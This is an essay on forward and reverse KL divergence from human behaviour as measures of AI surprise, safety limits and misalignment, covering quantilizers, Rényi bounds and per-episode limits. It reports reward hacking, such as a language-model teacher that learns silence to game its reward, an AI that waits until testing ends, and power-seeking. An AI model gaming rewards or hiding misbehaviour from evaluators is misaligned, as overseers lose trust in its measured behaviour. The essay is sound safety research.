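Only 11 people gave valid ratings. A test across all three groups found a significant difference (p = 0.037), but participants rated how much they liked the behaviour, and people can like a car for being safe as well as for being predictable. The study is better evidence for the combined method than for reverse KL as a measure of surprise. It also shows that meeting expectations can be unsafe, because participants were wrong about how brakes behave in sleet, and the car that best matched their expectations nearly hit the vehicle in front.

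#### Misjudged probabilities

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, raise a different difficulty, which is that people may misperceive the probabilities of what a model will do. Their argument draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. In that account, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. If a is the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as a given one, people treat it as

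aᵞ / [aᵞ + (1 − a)ᵞ]^(1/γ),

where γ lies between 0 and 1 for most people, and a value of 1 would mean no distortion. Deleting the account is the most extreme outcome in the refund example, so a is simply its probability, 0.0001. If γ were 0.6, people would treat this as about 0.004, and the surprisal of a deletion would drop from 9.2 to 5.5 nats.

Liu and colleagues assume that the distortion has the same shape for a model's outputs as for money, because measuring people's perceived probabilities over so many possible outputs is impractical. They also prove a limit on how much value people lose when a model's outputs differ from the perceived distribution. The limit uses a KL divergence with the perceived distribution first, but it would also hold in the other order, so it is not a reason to prefer either direction. In their experiments, training models with the distortion built in made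 stored training data work as well as freshly generated data on a test of following instructions. This result doesn't show how surprised anyone would be by a given output. Prospect theory describes how heavily people weigh an outcome when they choose, which may not match how much it would surprise them, since someone can worry a great deal about a rare loss and still be astonished when it happens.

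### Improbable events that surprise no one

Surprisal can be an inaccurate measure of how surprised someone is, even when we know what they expected. It is above zero for the most likely event unless that event was certain, so every ordinary refund in the refund example counts as 0.511 nats of surprise. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström point out in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) that this conflicts with an earlier experiment, in which people reported no surprise when the most expected event happened.

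Three researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, wanted to detect surprising behaviour on the road. They used a model trained on real traffic to predict where each vehicle would be a moment later, as a probability distribution over positions. They then compared four measures of how surprising the vehicle's actual behaviour was, given those predictions.

| Measure | What it compares | When it is zero |
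|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | The event with the earlier prediction | The event was certain |
| Residual Information | The event's probability with that of the likeliest event | The likeliest event happens |
| Bayesian surprise | The prediction before new evidence with the prediction after it | The prediction stays the same |
| Antithesis | The same two predictions, but only for outcomes that were unexpected and have become likelier | No unexpected outcome has become likelier |

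Residual Information is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the most likely event divided by the probability of the event that happened. In the refund example, it subtracts 0.511 nats from every surprisal, so a refund scores zero and a deleted account scores 8.7. The average falls to 0.032 nats for the Narrow AI and 0.388 for another human. Subtracting the same amount from everyone leaves the ranking unchanged, so the Narrow AI still scores as less surprising than a human. But the amount varies between situations, so the ranking of two AIs can reverse if each is scored in the situations it reaches by itself.

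Residual Information also avoids a problem that surprisal has with continuous quantities such as position. To calculate the surprisal of a car's position, the analyst has to divide the road into small sections, and the surprisal grows as the sections shrink. Residual Information compares two probabilities for sections of the same size, so it approaches a fixed value as the sections shrink.

Neither measure accounts for whether an event matters. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues argue that an observation can be very improbable and still not affect what the observer believes next. Bayesian surprise and Antithesis respond to changes in belief instead. Antithesis also disregards changes that settle a question the observer already had in mind. For example, a driver behind a car that has been signalling for some time may think that either the car is about to change lanes or its driver has forgotten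 to turn the signal off. Neither outcome would be surprising, although learning which is true changes the prediction. The researchers say that a practical measure also needs to filter out irrelevant events, such as a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road, which may surprise a driver who sees it but makes no difference to their driving.

They demonstrated the measures on two events, a car suddenly cutting in front of another and a car stopping abruptly during a turn. As they had predicted, Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, and surprisal stayed above zero during normal driving. They chose both events because a driver had done something surprising, and didn't ask people how surprised they were, so the demonstration cannot show which measure best matches human surprise.

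#### Bayesian surprise

Bayesian surprise is also a KL divergence and is easy to confuse with forward or reverse KL. Itti and Baldi proposed it as a measure of how far an observation changes an observer's beliefs. *Novelty or Surprise?*, which sets out their theory, describes it as the KL divergence between the observer's beliefs after the observation and their beliefs before it, with the later beliefs first in the formula. These beliefs are distributions over explanations of what is happening, whereas forward and reverse KL compare two policies, which are distributions over actions.

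Suppose a manager is 99% sure that an AI handles refunds as human staff do, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the Reckless AI. The AI then deletes an account. The Reckless AI is about 2,000 times as likely as human staff to do this, so the manager's probability that it is the Reckless AI should rise from 1% to about 95%. The Bayesian surprise is 4.20 nats. The surprisal of the deletion is 6.17 nats, because the manager had given a deletion a probability of about 0.0021, counting both possibilities.

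*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) gives a formula in which surprisal equals Bayesian surprise plus the uncertainty about the observation that remains after the observer has updated their beliefs. In the example, 1.97 nats of uncertainty remain, because even someone who is nearly sure that the AI is the Reckless AI does not know which request will end in a deletion.

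Suppose the AI ends a message with an unusual phrase that humans and the Reckless AI would both use once in 10,000 messages. The surprisal is 9.21 nats, more than for the deletion, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the manager learns nothing from the phrase about which AI it is. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Itti and Baldi's own example, the "snow-screen paradox". Random dots on a television screen surprise a viewer at first. Each new pattern is extremely improbable, so surprisal stays high while the screen is on, but the viewer soon has nothing more to learn.

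Some evidence suggests that people's reactions follow changes in belief. In *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”*, children made predictions and then saw the outcomes. Their pupil responses, a physical sign of surprise, correlated with the calculated change in their beliefs. Maguire, Moser and colleagues, in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (2018), argue that an observation is surprising when it undermines a person's model and suggests a different cause. On that view, a deleted account surprises people because it suggests that something is wrong with the AI, while an odd phrase may not surprise them at all.

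People who update their beliefs also get used to an AI. The manager gave the Reckless AI a prior probability of 1%, so the manager's probability for any sequence of actions is at least 1% of the Reckless AI's probability for it. If the AI is the Reckless AI, the manager's total extra surprisal, compared with someone who knew this from the start, therefore never exceeds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however many requests the AI handles. Someone who kept expecting human behaviour would on average gain an extra 1.342 nats per request and pass 4.6 nats by the fourth. Reverse KL against a fixed human policy measures the surprise of someone who never updates. Gong and Zhang also assume fixed beliefs, and note that this assumption fits deep-seated biases better than a simple lack of information.

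### Surprising moves and unsurprising results

How surprising an AI is also depends on whether the observer is predicting its actions or their results. A thought experiment about chess shows how much the two can differ. A weak player faces a grandmaster and, before each of the grandmaster's moves, gives every legal move a probability. These forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the grandmaster makes, for example, one in ten of the moves given a 10% probability. In a second match, the opponent is a computer that picks its moves at random, using the same probabilities the weak player would give for the grandmaster.

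The computer and the grandmaster cause the same average surprisal in the same positions, since each makes a 10% move one time in ten. The computer follows the player's forecast exactly, so its reverse KL from the forecast is zero and all the surprisal it causes comes from its entropy. A grandmaster who has one settled choice in each position has no entropy, so all the surprisal is reverse KL.

The weak player will usually beat the computer, because it sometimes makes a terrible move by chance, but will almost always lose to the grandmaster. An unexpected move is good news for the player if it comes from the computer and bad news if it comes from the grandmaster. If the player gives the grandmaster a 99% chance of winning, losing has a surprisal of only 0.01 nats, however surprising the moves were.

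This shows that the player's expectations are inconsistent. Multiplying the forecasts for each move gives the distribution of whole games against the computer, most of which the player wins, but the player expects to lose to the grandmaster. People do not work out everything their forecasts imply forty moves later. A total KL based on someone's forecasts for each step can therefore misrepresent the results they expect, so an analyst who cares about results should ask about those separately.

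The best-known surprising move by an AI is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Google reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it, a surprisal of 9.2 nats. Google DeepMind (2026) recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Deleting an account in the refund example has the same surprisal, so surprisal cannot distinguish good unusual actions from bad ones.

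AlphaGo won four of the five games, a result that Google said no one had expected, including its own team. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his move 78, which Google also gave odds of 1 in 10,000. Humans, too, sometimes do things that are very unlikely under a model of human behaviour.

If AlphaGo was almost certain to play move 37, the reverse KL in that position was about 9.2 nats. Averaged over 100 of its moves, that would add only 0.09 nats to the score. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo before the match with Lee, explains on Google Arts & Culture that the 1 in 10,000 estimate came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The 9.2 nats therefore measure how improbable the move was under a model of human players, and the people watching may have been more or less surprised than that.

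## Which direction limits the chance of a dangerous act?

An employer who wants to stop an AI from deleting accounts needs to know how often an AI with a given score could still delete one. The guarantees below assume that the analyst knows the human policy exactly, and they can fail when the analyst has only an estimate.

### From a score to a limit on one event

We can get a guarantee about deletions by ignoring every other difference between the AI and humans. Refunds, requests for receipts and escalations all count as "no deletion", so each policy reduces to two probabilities. Grouping outcomes like this can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, a rule called the data-processing inequality. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, van Erven and Harremoës (2012) give the intuition that throwing away detail should not make two distributions easier to tell apart. The Narrow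 AI deletes exactly as often as humans do, so its reverse KL drops from 0.389 to zero when only deletions count. The Reckless AI differs from humans only in how often it deletes, so its reverse KL stays at 1.342.

Write p for the human probability of the event and q for the AI's. The forward KL between the two reduced policies is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

and swapping p and q gives the reverse KL. Neither can exceed the AI's full score in the same direction. If the full score is b, then q cannot be so large that the reduced score passes b.

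If humans never delete an account, p is zero and the forward expression becomes −ln(1 − q). A forward KL of at most b then allows the AI's deletion probability to be as high as 1 − e^(−b), which is 9.5% when b is 0.1. The reverse expression contains q ln(q/0), which is infinite unless q is zero, so any finite reverse KL rules out deletion.

The main argument for reverse KL as a safety measure is that it limits the chance of a dangerous act. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that maximise a reward while a KL limit keeps them near a trusted policy. They prefer reverse KL, which puts the AI first, because any outcome that is impossible under the trusted policy is also impossible for the AI as long as the divergence is finite.

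Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of what a limit on KL(past‖new) permits. This is the forward order here, although they call it "backward". A learner has two actions, one that past behaviour always took and one that it never took, and it estimates that the untried action is better. It then moves as much probability to the untried action as the limit allows. The paper prints that amount as e^(−δ) for a limit of δ, but its constraint gives 1 − e^(−δ), as above.

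In many cases, humans cause the event, but very rarely. If they cause it one time in a million, a reverse KL of 0.1 means the AI causes it at most about 1.2% of the time. The table gives the highest probability possible at each score.

| Direction, and how often humans cause the event | Score of 0.01 | Score of 0.1 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, never | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Reverse KL, once in 10,000 | 0.38% | 2.3% | 16% |
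| Reverse KL, once in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Reverse KL, once in a billion | 0.08% | 0.68% | 5.9% |
| Reverse KL, never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward figures would be almost the same for any of the human rates in the table. The reverse figures fall slowly as the event becomes rarer among humans. Making the event a thousand times rarer, from once in a million to once in a billion, lowers the reverse limit at a score of 0.1 by less than half. None of these limits can be tightened, because an AI that copies humans except that it causes the event more often can reach them exactly.

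Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the same reduction to AI systems that advise organisations. Park models a vendor's training as a limit on how far the system's recommendations can move from their baseline, with the new behaviour first in the KL divergence. Raising the frequency of a recommendation from 10% to 50% requires a limit of at least 0.51 nats. Starting from 1% requires 1.61 nats, and starting from 0.1% requires 2.76. With human behaviour as the baseline, a reverse KL of 2.76 nats would be enough for an AI to do half the time what humans do once in a thousand times. Park's own concern is that a limit tightened for safety also blocks legitimate changes of advice.

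The limit also covers the consequences of actions, such as a customer permanently losing their purchase history, if each action has the same possible consequences, with the same probabilities, whether the AI or a human takes it. The KL divergence between the two distributions of consequences then cannot exceed the divergence between the two distributions of actions. The limit holds for every event at once, including events that nobody thought to list. An analyst concerned with only one event could instead estimate how often the AI causes it.

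### What a safe threshold would cost

A lower threshold gives a tighter limit in the table, but it also rejects harmless AIs. Human staff in the refund example delete one account in 10,000. To guarantee that an AI deletes no more than one in 1,000, an evaluator would have to reject any AI with a reverse KL above 0.0014. The Narrow AI deletes no more accounts than humans do, yet its reverse KL is nearly 280 times that threshold. An AI that gives refunds to 68% of customers instead of 60% has a reverse KL of about 0.014, ten times the threshold.

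A looser threshold lets the Lapsing AI through. It copies humans 99% of the time and otherwise deletes the account, and its reverse KL is only 0.037. The penalty would be larger if humans deleted accounts less often, so one can ask how rare human deletions would have to be for the Lapsing AI to score as badly as the Narrow AI. With q equal to 0.01, the condition is roughly

0.01 × ln(0.01/p) − 0.01 = 0.389.

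The logarithm must be about 39.9, which puts p near 5 × 10^(−20), or one deletion in 20 billion billion requests. A company that handled a million requests a second would wait more than 600,000 years, on average, for a human to make that mistake. If humans make it more often than that, reverse KL penalizes a 1% chance of deleting a customer's account less than it penalizes giving too many refunds.

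If humans never delete accounts, the Lapsing AI's reverse KL is infinite. So is the reverse KL of an AI that deletes every account, and of one that deletes a single account in a trillion requests. Reverse KL is then a pass-or-fail test and cannot rank the AIs that fail.

### Dropped precautions

An AI can also do harm by leaving out something humans do. Suppose human staff send a random 1% of refund requests to a fraud team. An AI that never does this, but otherwise copies them, has a reverse KL of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and an infinite forward KL. In general, an AI with a reverse KL of 0.1 nats can completely drop a precaution that humans take in at most 9.5% of cases. Similarly, a forward KL of 0.1 nats allows an AI to commit an act that humans never commit in up to 9.5% of cases.

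Forward KL is infinite only if the AI never takes the precaution, so it gives weaker protection than one might expect from the infinite score. The table shows how rarely an AI can take a precaution and still score 0.1.

| Humans take the precaution | Lowest rate with forward KL of 0.1 | Lowest rate with reverse KL of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 29% | 28% |
| 10% of the time | 1.7% | 0.09% |
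| 1% of the time | once in 6 million | never |

The two directions give almost the same protection to a precaution that humans take half the time, but forward KL is much stricter when humans take it 10% of the time. For the random fraud check, forward KL permits a rate so low that it is practically the same as never checking. An evaluator who worries about both forbidden acts and missing precautions needs a limit on KL in each direction, and even then rare precautions have little protection.

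Reverse KL also depends on how finely the analyst divides up situations. Staff might lock an account whenever they see signs that a thief is using it, which happens in 1% of requests. An AI that leaves the account open in that situation has infinite reverse KL, because humans never do so. But if the records leave out the warning signs, the analyst sees only that humans lock 1% of accounts, and the same omission adds just 0.01 nats. Reverse KL can therefore heavily penalise skipping a precaution that humans always take in a recognisable situation, as long as the description of the situation includes what triggered the precaution. It adds almost no penalty for skipping precautions that humans apply at random, like the fraud check.

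### Limiting the largest ratio

A stricter measure looks only at the action for which the AI's probability is highest relative to the human one. The logarithm of that largest ratio is the Rényi divergence of infinite order:

D∞(AI‖human) = ln max [q(a)/p(a)],

where the maximum runs over all actions. Rényi divergences are a family of measures with a setting called the order. KL divergence has order 1, and van Erven and Harremoës prove that the value never falls as the order rises. A limit on the infinite-order divergence is therefore also a limit on KL divergence, but a limit on KL divergence leaves the largest ratio open. With a reverse KL of 0.1, an AI could cause a one-in-a-million event about 12,000 times as often as humans do.

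They also prove that no event has a larger ratio of AI probability to human probability than the single action with the largest ratio. If the infinite-order divergence is at most r, the AI's probability of any event is at most eʳ times the human probability. This limit shrinks in proportion to the human rate, whereas the reverse KL limit depends on that rate only through its logarithm. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls the infinite-order divergence a worst-case counterpart of KL divergence and explains its use in differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data. Under that standard, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor.

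The order of the arguments still matters, because the measure picks out the action the AI most overdoes relative to humans if the AI comes first, and the one it most neglects if humans come first.

| | Largest ratio of AI to human probability | Largest ratio of human to AI probability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | 1.6 (refund) | 15 (ask for a receipt) |
| Reckless AI | 2,001 (delete the account) | 1.25 (everything else) |
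| Lapsing AI | 101 (delete the account) | 1.01 (everything else) |

The Lapsing AI has the best KL score in both directions, but the deletions show up in its ratio of 101. Neither the ratio nor KL divergence depends on how much harm an action does.

#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a type of AI that keeps this ratio below a chosen limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her work with the example of an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If that goal doesn't account for market crashes, the most profitable plan might cause one. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions a human might take by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction.

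In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) defines a quantilizer with setting s as a system that keeps the fraction s of human behaviour, measured by probability, that its goal ranks highest. It then divides the remaining probabilities by s so that they add up to one. No action can then be more than 1/s times as likely as it is for humans. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of the staff's behaviour deletes at most one account in 1,000, ten times the staff's own rate, even if its goal ranks deletion highest.

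Its reverse KL can still be high. Van Erven and Harremoës show that when a distribution is restricted to a set of outcomes, its Rényi divergence from the original distribution is the negative logarithm of the set's original probability. This holds at every order, including order 1, which is KL. For the top tenth, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, which is higher than the Reckless AI's 1.342. An evaluator who knew only that reverse KL was 2.303 could not rule out that the AI was deleting 32% of accounts.

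The ratio also limits expected harm. If each deletion costs a customer £5,000 and human staff cause an average loss of 50p per request, the quantilizer that keeps the top tenth causes an average loss of at most £5. Carey restates Taylor's proof that this tenfold limit holds for any harm that the stated goal leaves out. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the part of the score that the goal leaves out can only represent harm. A strategy that takes any action humans never take has no guarantee, because that action might be arbitrarily harmful. *explained simply quantilizers*, an online post, argues that Taylor's second proof matters more than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which developers already pursue with KL penalties.

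The guarantee disappears if human behaviour also has hidden benefits of unlimited size, and Carey proves that only exact imitation is then safe. For example, a quantilizer may rank the random fraud check low and discard it if the stated goal doesn't count the large losses the check prevents. Like reverse KL, a limit on the ratio of AI to human probability can therefore let the AI leave out protective actions that humans take.

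Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed goals, such as a video pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true objective than AIs trained only to maximise the flawed goal. But they did clearly better than plain imitation in only one task, and somewhat worse in the other two. The trained systems only approximated the quantilizer's probabilities, so the proofs did not strictly apply to them.

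A low limit on the ratio can also make an AI useless. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. Its attempts to imitate a person's solution usually fail, so a quantilizer built on those attempts will also usually fail unless it keeps only a very small top fraction of them. Divergences of lower order would leave the AI freer to solve the puzzle in its own way, but they also let some actions become much more likely than they are for humans.

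There is also no standard way to choose the fraction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe, even though nobody has inspected each apple. But to choose the fraction, someone still has to estimate how bad human behaviour is on average and decide how much risk to accept.

#### A limit on both sides

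Sarafian and colleagues propose a rule that also covers omissions. It requires the new probability of each action to stay between a minimum and a maximum multiple of its old probability. They propose this because a learner's estimate of how good an action is has an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the action appears in the data. Estimates for rare actions are the least reliable, so large changes to their probabilities are the riskiest.

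They tested the rule on recordings of people playing four Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a policy trained only to imitate the players scored 1,761. The best policy under the new rule, with multiples between 0.25 and 1.75, scored 2,431. When the multiples ran from 0 to 2, so that the policy could drop actions completely, the score fell to 473. This fits the idea that the minimum preserves valuable human actions, although the maximum also changed. In *Q\*bert*, the version with no minimum scored highest of all the methods tested, so dropping human actions sometimes helps.

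### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event. It is the same in both directions and always finite, but it treats moving 1% of the AI's probability to deletions the same as moving 1% to refunds. At a distance of 0.1, an AI could, 10% of the time, do something humans never do.

Cohen and colleagues raise a stronger objection. They prove that if an AI gets as much reward as possible while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy, the only actions it can be more likely to take than the trusted policy are those that maximize reward.

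If some other action had become more likely, we could move a tiny amount of probability from it to the best action. That would lower the other action's contribution to the distance by that amount and raise the best action's contribution by at most the same amount, so the AI would still be within the limit. But its reward would be higher, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible.

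If a flaw in the reward makes a dangerous action look best, the AI will make that action as likely as the KL limit allows, however trustworthy the human policy is. A reverse KL limit allows the action less probability the rarer it is among humans, and rules it out if humans never take it.

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, in either direction. A score of 0.1 therefore keeps the probability of every event within about 22 percentage points of its human probability. This limit is useful for common events, such as the precaution that humans take half the time, but for rare events it is much looser than the limits above.

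### Limits per step and limits per episode

A per-step limit that looks strict may still allow a high chance of an accident over a whole episode. Suppose humans cause a certain accident once in a million steps, and the AI's reverse KL is at most 0.01 nats at every step. The AI's chance of causing the accident can then be as high as 0.16% per step. Over 1,000 steps, its chance of at least one accident could reach 79%, compared with 0.1% for humans.

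This happens because KL divergence adds up over an episode, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 nats each give a total of 10 nats. An AI with a total reverse KL of 10 nats could always follow a course that humans follow in about one episode out of 22,000 (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000). Episode length makes no difference for an act that humans never do in any situation, because the AI's probability of that act must be zero at every step for reverse KL to stay finite.

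Ratio limits grow even faster, because the ratios multiply. If an AI can be at most twice as likely as humans to take any action, over 20 steps it can be about a million times as likely to complete a particular sequence. Carey's analysis avoids this by treating a policy for the entire episode as one action, so the limit applies to the whole episode.

A limit on the average per step is weaker still, because the AI can exceed it at a few steps and stay below it at the rest. Cohen and colleagues showed this in an experiment with Mixtral, a language model. They trained one extra layer to adjust Mixtral's token probabilities, and the adjusted model played a teacher that earned a reward when its student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral wrote the student's replies. They also used it as the fixed policy from which they measured reverse KL, so they knew the reference probabilities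 exactly, although Mixtral only approximates how people write.

They first tried the usual method of subtracting a constant penalty for each nat of divergence per token. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and a larger penalty stopped the teacher from learning at all. They then allowed the teacher a fixed total of 10 or 20 nats of divergence for a transcript of 256 tokens.

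With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Silence reliably earned reward because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which gave half the maximum. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher could not stay silent every time, but it used almost all 10 nats trying. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained a silent teacher, the original Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. When another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared transcripts, it judged the original Mixtral's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

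Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the transcript without changing the total allowance, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with an allowance of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. It should have become less frequent if the average per token measured how far the teacher had strayed. They advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token.

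## Does a high or low score in either direction show misalignment?

Here, an AI is misaligned when it acts against what the people concerned want. Neither direction of KL divergence measures what people want, so to judge misalignment from a score, an evaluator has to assume that people want the AI to do what humans do. That assumption can be wrong, because an AI may get a high score by behaving better than humans, or a low score by behaving as badly as they do.

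### Honest AIs and dishonest staff

In a hypothetical shop, customers ask whether the warranty covers their broken kettle, and it always does. Staff tell the truth with probability 0.90 and falsely say the warranty has run out with probability 0.10, which saves them some paperwork. The customers and the owner both want the truth. The table shows the scores of four AIs, first against the whole staff and then against one employee who never lies.

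| How often the AI lies | Forward KL, whole staff | Reverse KL, whole staff | Forward KL, honest employee | Reverse KL, honest employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | infinite | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.010 | infinite |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 20% | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.223 | infinite |

The AI that never lies has an infinite forward KL from the staff, because the staff sometimes lie. The AI that lies 20% of the time, twice as often as the staff, has a lower KL in both directions than the two AIs that lie less than the staff. Both scores are zero at the staff's rate of lying and rise on either side of it, so a score alone can't show whether an AI is more or less honest than the staff.

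When the reference is the honest employee, forward KL ranks the four AIs by honesty, and reverse KL is infinite for any AI that ever lies. But reverse KL can still penalise an AI for doing better than any employee. Suppose an AI always tells the truth and, in half its conversations, also books the repair, which no employee ever does. Customers are glad of the help, but the AI's reverse KL is infinite against either reference. AlphaGo's move 37 was likewise a good move that humans would hardly ever make.

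The analyst could treat "tells the truth" and "tells the truth and books the repair" as one action, which would make the AI's divergence from the honest employee zero. But the analyst must know which differences matter to customers before deciding which actions to merge.

### Misaligned AIs with low scores

The AI that lies 10% of the time scores zero in both directions against the staff, because they lie just as often. More data on staff behaviour would therefore never show that the AI is misaligned.

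People can also object to an AI because it passes for a human. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) suggests that a robot with human-like movements can reduce accidents and gain people's trust, but warns that someone could use a human-like agent to cheat in competitive games. A program that plays exactly like a person scores zero in both directions, even though its opponents don't want to play against it.

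An AI that behaves badly only rarely can also get a low score. The Lapsing AI deletes about one customer account in a hundred, and its forward and reverse KL are only 0.0096 and 0.037 nats. Even an AI that made no such mistakes during testing might make them later. *Embedded Agency* notes that a system working against its designers has a reason to wait until testing is over. A low score is evidence about the AI's behaviour in the tested situations, and it applies to other situations only if the AI behaves the same way there.

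### Whose behaviour should the AI match?

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on human-like agents in video games, raises the questions of which humans a machine should imitate and whether all human behaviour is a valid target. It describes human-like behaviour as a set of overlapping and partly conflicting patterns with no sharp boundary. It proposes using human-likeness as a constraint on an agent that pursues some other goal, because behaviour that is clearly not human-like is often easier to identify.

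Whether a misalignment test should use a population or a trusted person as the reference depends on which mistake the evaluator can better tolerate. If the reference is the whole staff, a vice that is common among them adds little to the divergence. Using one honest employee instead makes the vice raise the divergence, but so does any harmless habit the AI shares with other employees and not with her. If she always offers a replacement kettle and her equally honest colleague always offers a repair, an AI that copies the colleague has an infinite divergence from her in both directions.

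Someone also has to decide which people to trust, and that decision supplies the information about what people want, which the formulas lack. Cohen and colleagues trust people only to avoid particular outcomes, so an AI's closeness to those people is evidence only about whether it will avoid those outcomes. For example, an employee who never lies about warranties may still be rude, and an AI that copied her would be rude too.

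An alternative is to infer what people want from their behaviour and judge the AI against that. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk on learning goals from human feedback, Dragan (2023) explains why this is hard. The method needs a model of how people's wants lead to their choices, and researchers usually assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they pick better options more often but make random errors. Dragan calls this assumption useful but wrong. In the shop example, it might lead researchers to treat the lies as random errors when they are a way to avoid paperwork.

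Dragan also reports a theoretical result that even a small error in the model of human choice can badly distort the inferred goals if it is in the wrong place. A better model of human choice guarantees better inferred goals under a further assumption about how behaviour depends on goals, but she thinks this assumption is probably not quite true of people.

### Staying close to trusted people

The case for keeping an AI's behaviour close to human behaviour starts from the difficulty of writing down everything people want. Cohen and colleagues cite three earlier results to argue that maximising a reward that leaves something out is dangerous. When resources are limited, pursuing only some of the things people value can be arbitrarily bad for the rest. Policies that maximise reward tend to seek power. And to be nearly certain of the highest possible reward for a long time, an AI has to control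 anything that could interfere, including people.

A limit on reverse KL from trusted humans' policy rules out harmful actions that those humans would never take, and nobody has to list the actions in advance. By this argument, a low reverse KL is good evidence of safety if the reference humans are trusted, their probabilities are known, and the score covers whole episodes. A high score is not evidence of danger, because it can also come from actions that trusted people avoid for harmless reasons.

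#### The cost to performance

An AI that has to stay close to humans may be unable to do much better than them. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and they aim for performance that is "decently" superhuman and not catastrophic. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is more pessimistic about quantilizers, which sample from the best-ranked fraction of human behaviour. It argues that however much more powerful a quantilizer is than the model it samples from, it is also that much more dangerous.

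Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, describe a tension between stopping an AI from gaming its reward and letting it improve. Some invented numbers illustrate a severe case. A safe reference policy earns a measured reward of 10. A better policy earns 15 and has a reverse KL of 3 nats from the reference, while a cheating policy earns 40 and has a reverse KL of 5 nats. If a designer subtracts a fixed penalty per nat, the better policy beats the reference only if the penalty is below 1.67 and beats the cheating policy only if it is above 12.5, so no penalty ranks the better policy first.

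Their own method doesn't require a trusted policy. Before learning from a new experience, the system simulates two short training runs, one with the experience and one without. It rates the two resulting policies using its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the rating. In one test, an agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it, and the highest-scoring routine moves the box down. An ordinary learner adopted that routine, and the new method prevented it.

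On seven simulated tasks, the method did about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. In the three tasks with simulated robots, a policy frozen after its initial training did substantially worse, which suggests that staying with a safe policy limits performance. But the frozen policy had learned only from random movements, so it was a much weaker reference than a competent human. The method also still requires someone to find starting data that contains no cheating.

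#### Human-like actions with superhuman effects

An AI that behaves much like humans may also exceed human ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train AI systems on the writing of a vast number of people, so an AI that imitates them can combine more knowledge than any one person has. It can also use software tools and search through options much faster than a person can.

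One reply is to compare the AI with particular trusted people instead of all human writers. If the AI might take an action that those people never would, reverse KL is still infinite, however skilled the AI is. But this reply is incomplete because the same action can have different consequences when an AI takes it. For example, an AI could crash a market by placing a million unusual orders in a minute, although a human trader who places one such order has little effect. To catch this, the analyst would have to include the speed and number of actions in the description of the behaviour.

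#### Unfamiliar situations

When an AI meets a situation that the records of trusted people's behaviour don't cover, a model fitted to those records may give some probability to acts those people would never commit. Cohen and colleagues propose that the AI ask a human for help when it is unsure what the trusted people would do. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build their version of this efficiently, and that a continuing need for human help could be a serious drawback.

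*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) offers a different protection, which is also theoretical. Its agent has a reward-seeking part that is not allowed to act in some situations. If the designer sets one parameter high enough, this part is never the first to take an action of any given simple kind. The AI may then take actions of that kind more often than before, but it does not introduce them.

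### High measured reward at a small KL divergence

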